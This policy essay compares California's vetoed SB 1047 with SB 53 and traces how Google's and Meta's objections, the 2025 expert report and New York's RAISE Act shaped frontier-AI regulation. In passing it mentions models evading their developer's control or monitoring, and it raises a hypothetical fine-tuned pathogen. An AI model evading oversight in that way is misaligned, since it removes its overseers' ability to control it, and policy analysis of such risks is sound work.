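When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticised it for selecting models by size and ignoring how people used them. A year later he signed SB 53, which does both. The bills differ mainly in what developers have to do. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a dangerous model and its liability for critical harm, although Newsom objected to neither in his veto message. How much SB 1047 required of developers therefore probably mattered more to him than the reasons he gave.

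### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom (2024) described as central to the debate whether the state should regulate a model based on its cost and computing or on the risks it actually poses. He thought a law confined to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

He also objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. This was a little misleading, because SB 1047's main duties concerned a model's potential for catastrophe, and a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' emails would have had no duties under the bill.

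These criticisms would lead to different laws. Covering dangerous small models would have applied the law to many more developers, while covering only high-risk uses would have removed most pre-release duties. Newsom did not say which he preferred. He asked for rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about what AI systems can do and how that is changing.

Newsom accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that companies had to adopt safety protocols. He also wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

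### How closely did he follow Google and Meta?

Google's letter comes closest to Newsom's veto message. In the letter, Alice Friend argued that the bill would do little about known risks, and Newsom pointed to more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He also shared both companies' concern about innovation.

Meta's arguments fared worse. Newsom rejected Rob Sherman's complaint about fragmented regulation by defending state action. He did not mention open-weight models or liability for other people's misuse, the main subjects of Sherman's letter. He also did not call the bill's standards vague, although the European Audiovisual Observatory summarises his reason for the veto as the bill's unclear application and consequences. He did describe AI as "a technology still in its infancy" and praise the US AI Safety Institute's work on guidance,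 which is fairly close to Sherman's point that nobody had agreed on the tests.

Even a close match between Newsom's veto message and the companies' objections would not show that they persuaded him, because others had made similar criticisms. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition had made both of his main criticisms in March 2024. Zoe Lofgren had described AI safety science as "still in its infancy" in her August letter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had written that the bill would harm American innovation, according to Fortune (2024). Newsom then chose Li, whose AI start-up had raised $230 million, to help lead a group of experts on new safeguards.

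Newsom had also warned against overregulation in May, before either company sent its letter. In September he told a conference held by the software company Salesforce that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", KQED reports. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) attributes much the same worry to Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies, like many others, may have strengthened a view that Newsom already held.

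### Was he right about size?

Evidence since the veto supports Newsom's criticism of the size threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. SB 1047 would not have covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the same month. Anthropic said the model used fewer than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025).

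Yet Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model after Claude 3.7 Sonnet would need stricter safeguards, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The company reserved those safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a statement of 4 December by Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the threshold look weaker still. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that set new performance records. That figure includes training done after a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026),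 a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 1047's original threshold would therefore have missed most of a leading developer's models two years after the veto.

SB 1047 might still have covered the most dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, the bill could have covered the line of models whose hacking ability led Anthropic to restrict access in April 2026. But Nesov is an outsider, and Kaplan's figures concern only Anthropic, so they do not show how much computing Google or Meta used.

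Regulators could have lowered the computing threshold, but not the $100 million minimum. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. Matching a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations would then take 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, that would cost $25 million, so the bill would not have covered the new model whatever computing threshold the regulators chose.

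Part of the difficulty is that developers can greatly improve a model after its initial training. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, were almost equally good at predicting text after that stage, but Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan proposes judging finished models by what they can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI they do.

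Newsom's preference for looking at deployment has a different weakness, which is timing. Computing is a crude measure, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training, whereas the developer can test a model's abilities only once it exists and measure its effects on the public only after release. A rule that depends on high-risk use therefore comes too late to protect a model from theft during training.

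### What Newsom's experts recommended

Newsom convened the expert group to supply the analysis he thought SB 1047 lacked. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the final report in June 2025 and described its purpose as developing "workable guardrails" from an empirical study of frontier models. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had supported SB 1047, and Ion Stoica, who had testified against it.

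Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill, but they rejected the argument that lawmakers should wait for AI to cause a disaster. They observed that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. They also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in one evaluation. Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early warning threshold for cyberattacks, which meant that a later version might soon give attackers substantial help.

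The experts agreed with much of Meta's complaint about testing. They called current evaluation methods "nascent and ad hoc" and less rigorous than those in longer-established fields. Meta had used the lack of agreed tests to argue against the bill, but the experts saw it as a reason to make companies disclose more. If companies publish what they test and what they find, outsiders can compare methods and learn which ones work.

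The experts summed up this approach as "trust but verify". Besides disclosure, they favoured whistleblower protection, outside testing and a system for reporting incidents. They argued that publishing the information would cost relatively little because companies already produce much of it for their own use. Their case studies included tobacco companies, which had suppressed research on the harm their products caused, though the experts did not suggest that AI developers had the same motives.

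Bommasani and colleagues recommended against using a computing threshold alone. They thought it worked best as an easy first filter to identify companies that deserved closer attention. They were also wary of thresholds based on ordinary measures of company size, because a small firm can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) said the law built on the experts' recommendations. Wiener was again the author. Of the three sponsors the California Legislature lists, Economic Security California Action and Encode (then called Encode Justice) had also sponsored SB 1047.

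*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in AGORA's database of AI legislation, keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its minimum cost. The law places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model above the threshold and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Google and Meta easily meet the revenue test.

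A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from using its models internally.

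| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 10^26 operations |
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care | The developer's own published framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No direct ban |
| Damages for critical harm | Yes, if the developer broke the law | None under SB 53 |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
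| Shutdown capability | Required | None |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

The law defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than SB 1047 defined critical harm. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A cyberattack in which a criminal used a model and closely directed every step might fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

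SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger or a violation. It also sets up a group to plan CalCompute, if the state provides the money. But it is weaker than the experts' slogan, because it doesn't require anyone outside a company to check whether its published claims are true. A developer only has to explain how it approaches outside assessment.

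### The fine-tuned pathogen under SB 53

The change matters most for open-weight models. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a large company publishes the weights of a $150 million model, and a group spends $2 million fine-tuning it to make a pathogen that kills thousands. Under SB 1047's final text, the company could have owed damages to the victims and a fine of up to $15 million if it had been careless.

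Under SB 53, the company would have to report the incident if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each violation if the company had misled the public about the risks, failed to report the incident or violated its own framework. The law does not let the Attorney General seek damages for the victims, and it does not specifically require the company to plan for modified copies.

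Victims' families could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves existing law in place. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care. SB 53 does not, although the Legislature says in an introductory passage that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care".

SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable. If Meta released a covered model that it had promised in its framework to hold back, the state could fine the company. But Meta could rewrite the framework, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

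### Which objections mattered most?

| Objection | Newsom's veto message | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade associations: size is a poor guide to danger | Agreed | Same computing threshold |
| Trade associations: regulate uses instead | Sympathetic | Not adopted |
| Google: little protection against known risks | Similar criticism | Still limited to catastrophes |
| Google and Meta: less innovation | Shared the concern | Far lighter duties |
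| Meta: no agreed tests | Wanted more science | Developers choose and describe their own |
| Meta: liability for other people's misuse | Not mentioned | No new liability for the harm |
| Meta: fewer open models | Not mentioned | No direct ban on release |
| Meta: fragmented regulation | Defended state action | State law, with some room for federal standards |

The objections about size and deployment were not decisive in themselves, since Newsom signed SB 53 even though they applied to it too. SB 53's introduction acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, but leaves that problem to later legislation.

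A more charitable explanation is that a poor threshold does less damage if the duties attached to it are light. If the later law wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish some documents, whereas SB 1047 could have led to an audit or a court order. Newsom could consistently have thought that computing power was good enough for deciding who must disclose information, but not for deciding who might have to withhold a model. Under either explanation, he treated the two bills differently because SB 1047's duties were more severe.

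New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amendments that would bring it closer to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services.

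Both states kept the disclosure requirements but dropped the release ban. This is weaker evidence than two independent decisions would be, because Hochul deliberately followed California. The AI Alliance, which Meta helped found, opposed the RAISE Act, but neither Google nor Meta appears to have led a public campaign against it.

### What the companies did about state laws

Meta welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it. A spokesperson said the company supported balanced regulation and called the law "a positive step in that direction", according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. But TechCrunch reported that Meta had lobbied against the bill, so its praise shows at most that it found the law acceptable. Tech Policy Press described the industry's reactions as more mixed than its reactions to SB 1047, with Anthropic supporting SB 53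 before it became law. Google does not appear to have endorsed or opposed the law publicly in its own name.

Meta was also preparing to influence future laws. In August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53, it announced a political committee to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation, and put $20 million into it. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections across the country. This spending is consistent with Meta's acceptance of SB 53, since a company can tolerate a mild law and still spend heavily to prevent a stricter one.

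Both companies also had an interest in federal pre-emption, where a national law overrides state laws. In March 2025 Google urged the White House to support pre-emption of state laws on frontier models. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft wanted the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Senators voted 99–1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

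Sherman's complaint about fragmentation still applies after SB 1047's veto, and SB 53 only partly addresses it. SB 53 blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting system in place of California's if the federal one is at least as strict. But New York has a different deadline for incident reports. National companies complain about this kind of inconsistency, even though meeting the stricter deadline would not be very hard.

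### Why Google signed the European code and Meta refused

In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, which gave Google and Meta another chance to show which rules they would accept. The code is meant to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, and it covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that signatories could expect more legal certainty, while other developers would face more inspections.

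Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that the company would not sign the code. He said that it created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and went far beyond the AI Act. He also thought it would "throttle" the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back companies that wanted to build on them. Sherman had made much the same complaints about SB 1047, including the harm to businesses that use other companies' models.

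Google announced on 30 July that it would sign the EU's code of practice for AI. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it expressed reservations about departures from European copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. It worried that the AI Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, but hoped they would give Europeans access to secure, advanced tools. Kroet (2025) reported that Meta was then the only American technology giant to have refused to sign.

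SB 1047 did not deal with copyright, which complicates the comparison. But xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so Meta could have accepted that chapter and rejected the rest. Its refusal suggests that it objected to safety rules for reasons beyond how California had drafted its bill. Meta still had to comply with the AI Act. Google's signature suggests that it could work with fairly detailed safety duties, at least when the Act already applied and signing made compliance easier.

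### Where the companies stood in late 2026

By December 2026, Google had come to accept more oversight than its 2024 letter implied. Its own plan includes audits of frontier models before release, so its remaining disagreement with SB 1047 is largely about who should regulate.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went further by backing the September 2026 call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a slowdown in frontier AI development, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg*. His support matters because he runs the laboratory that builds Gemini. But it does not commit Google, whose published plan concerns standards and audits and does not depend on slowing development. Hassabis had also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk a year before Google opposed SB 1047, so his views have differed from the company's lobbying before.

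At Meta, an executive's opinion can be harder to separate from company policy. Yann LeCun's posts against SB 1047 expressed his own views. But Mark Zuckerberg runs the company and controls most of the shareholders' votes, so his August 2026 call for fewer barriers to open models is a good guide to what Meta wants from Washington. It is not a position on any particular bill, and Meta does not appear to have publicly supported or opposed the three main federal proposals on frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act.

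Those proposals would restore much of what California dropped. Each would let the federal government block dangerous models, and the SAFE AI Act would add liability for some harms. None would override stronger state laws, so Meta could still raise its 2024 objections to release bans, liability and fragmented regulation.
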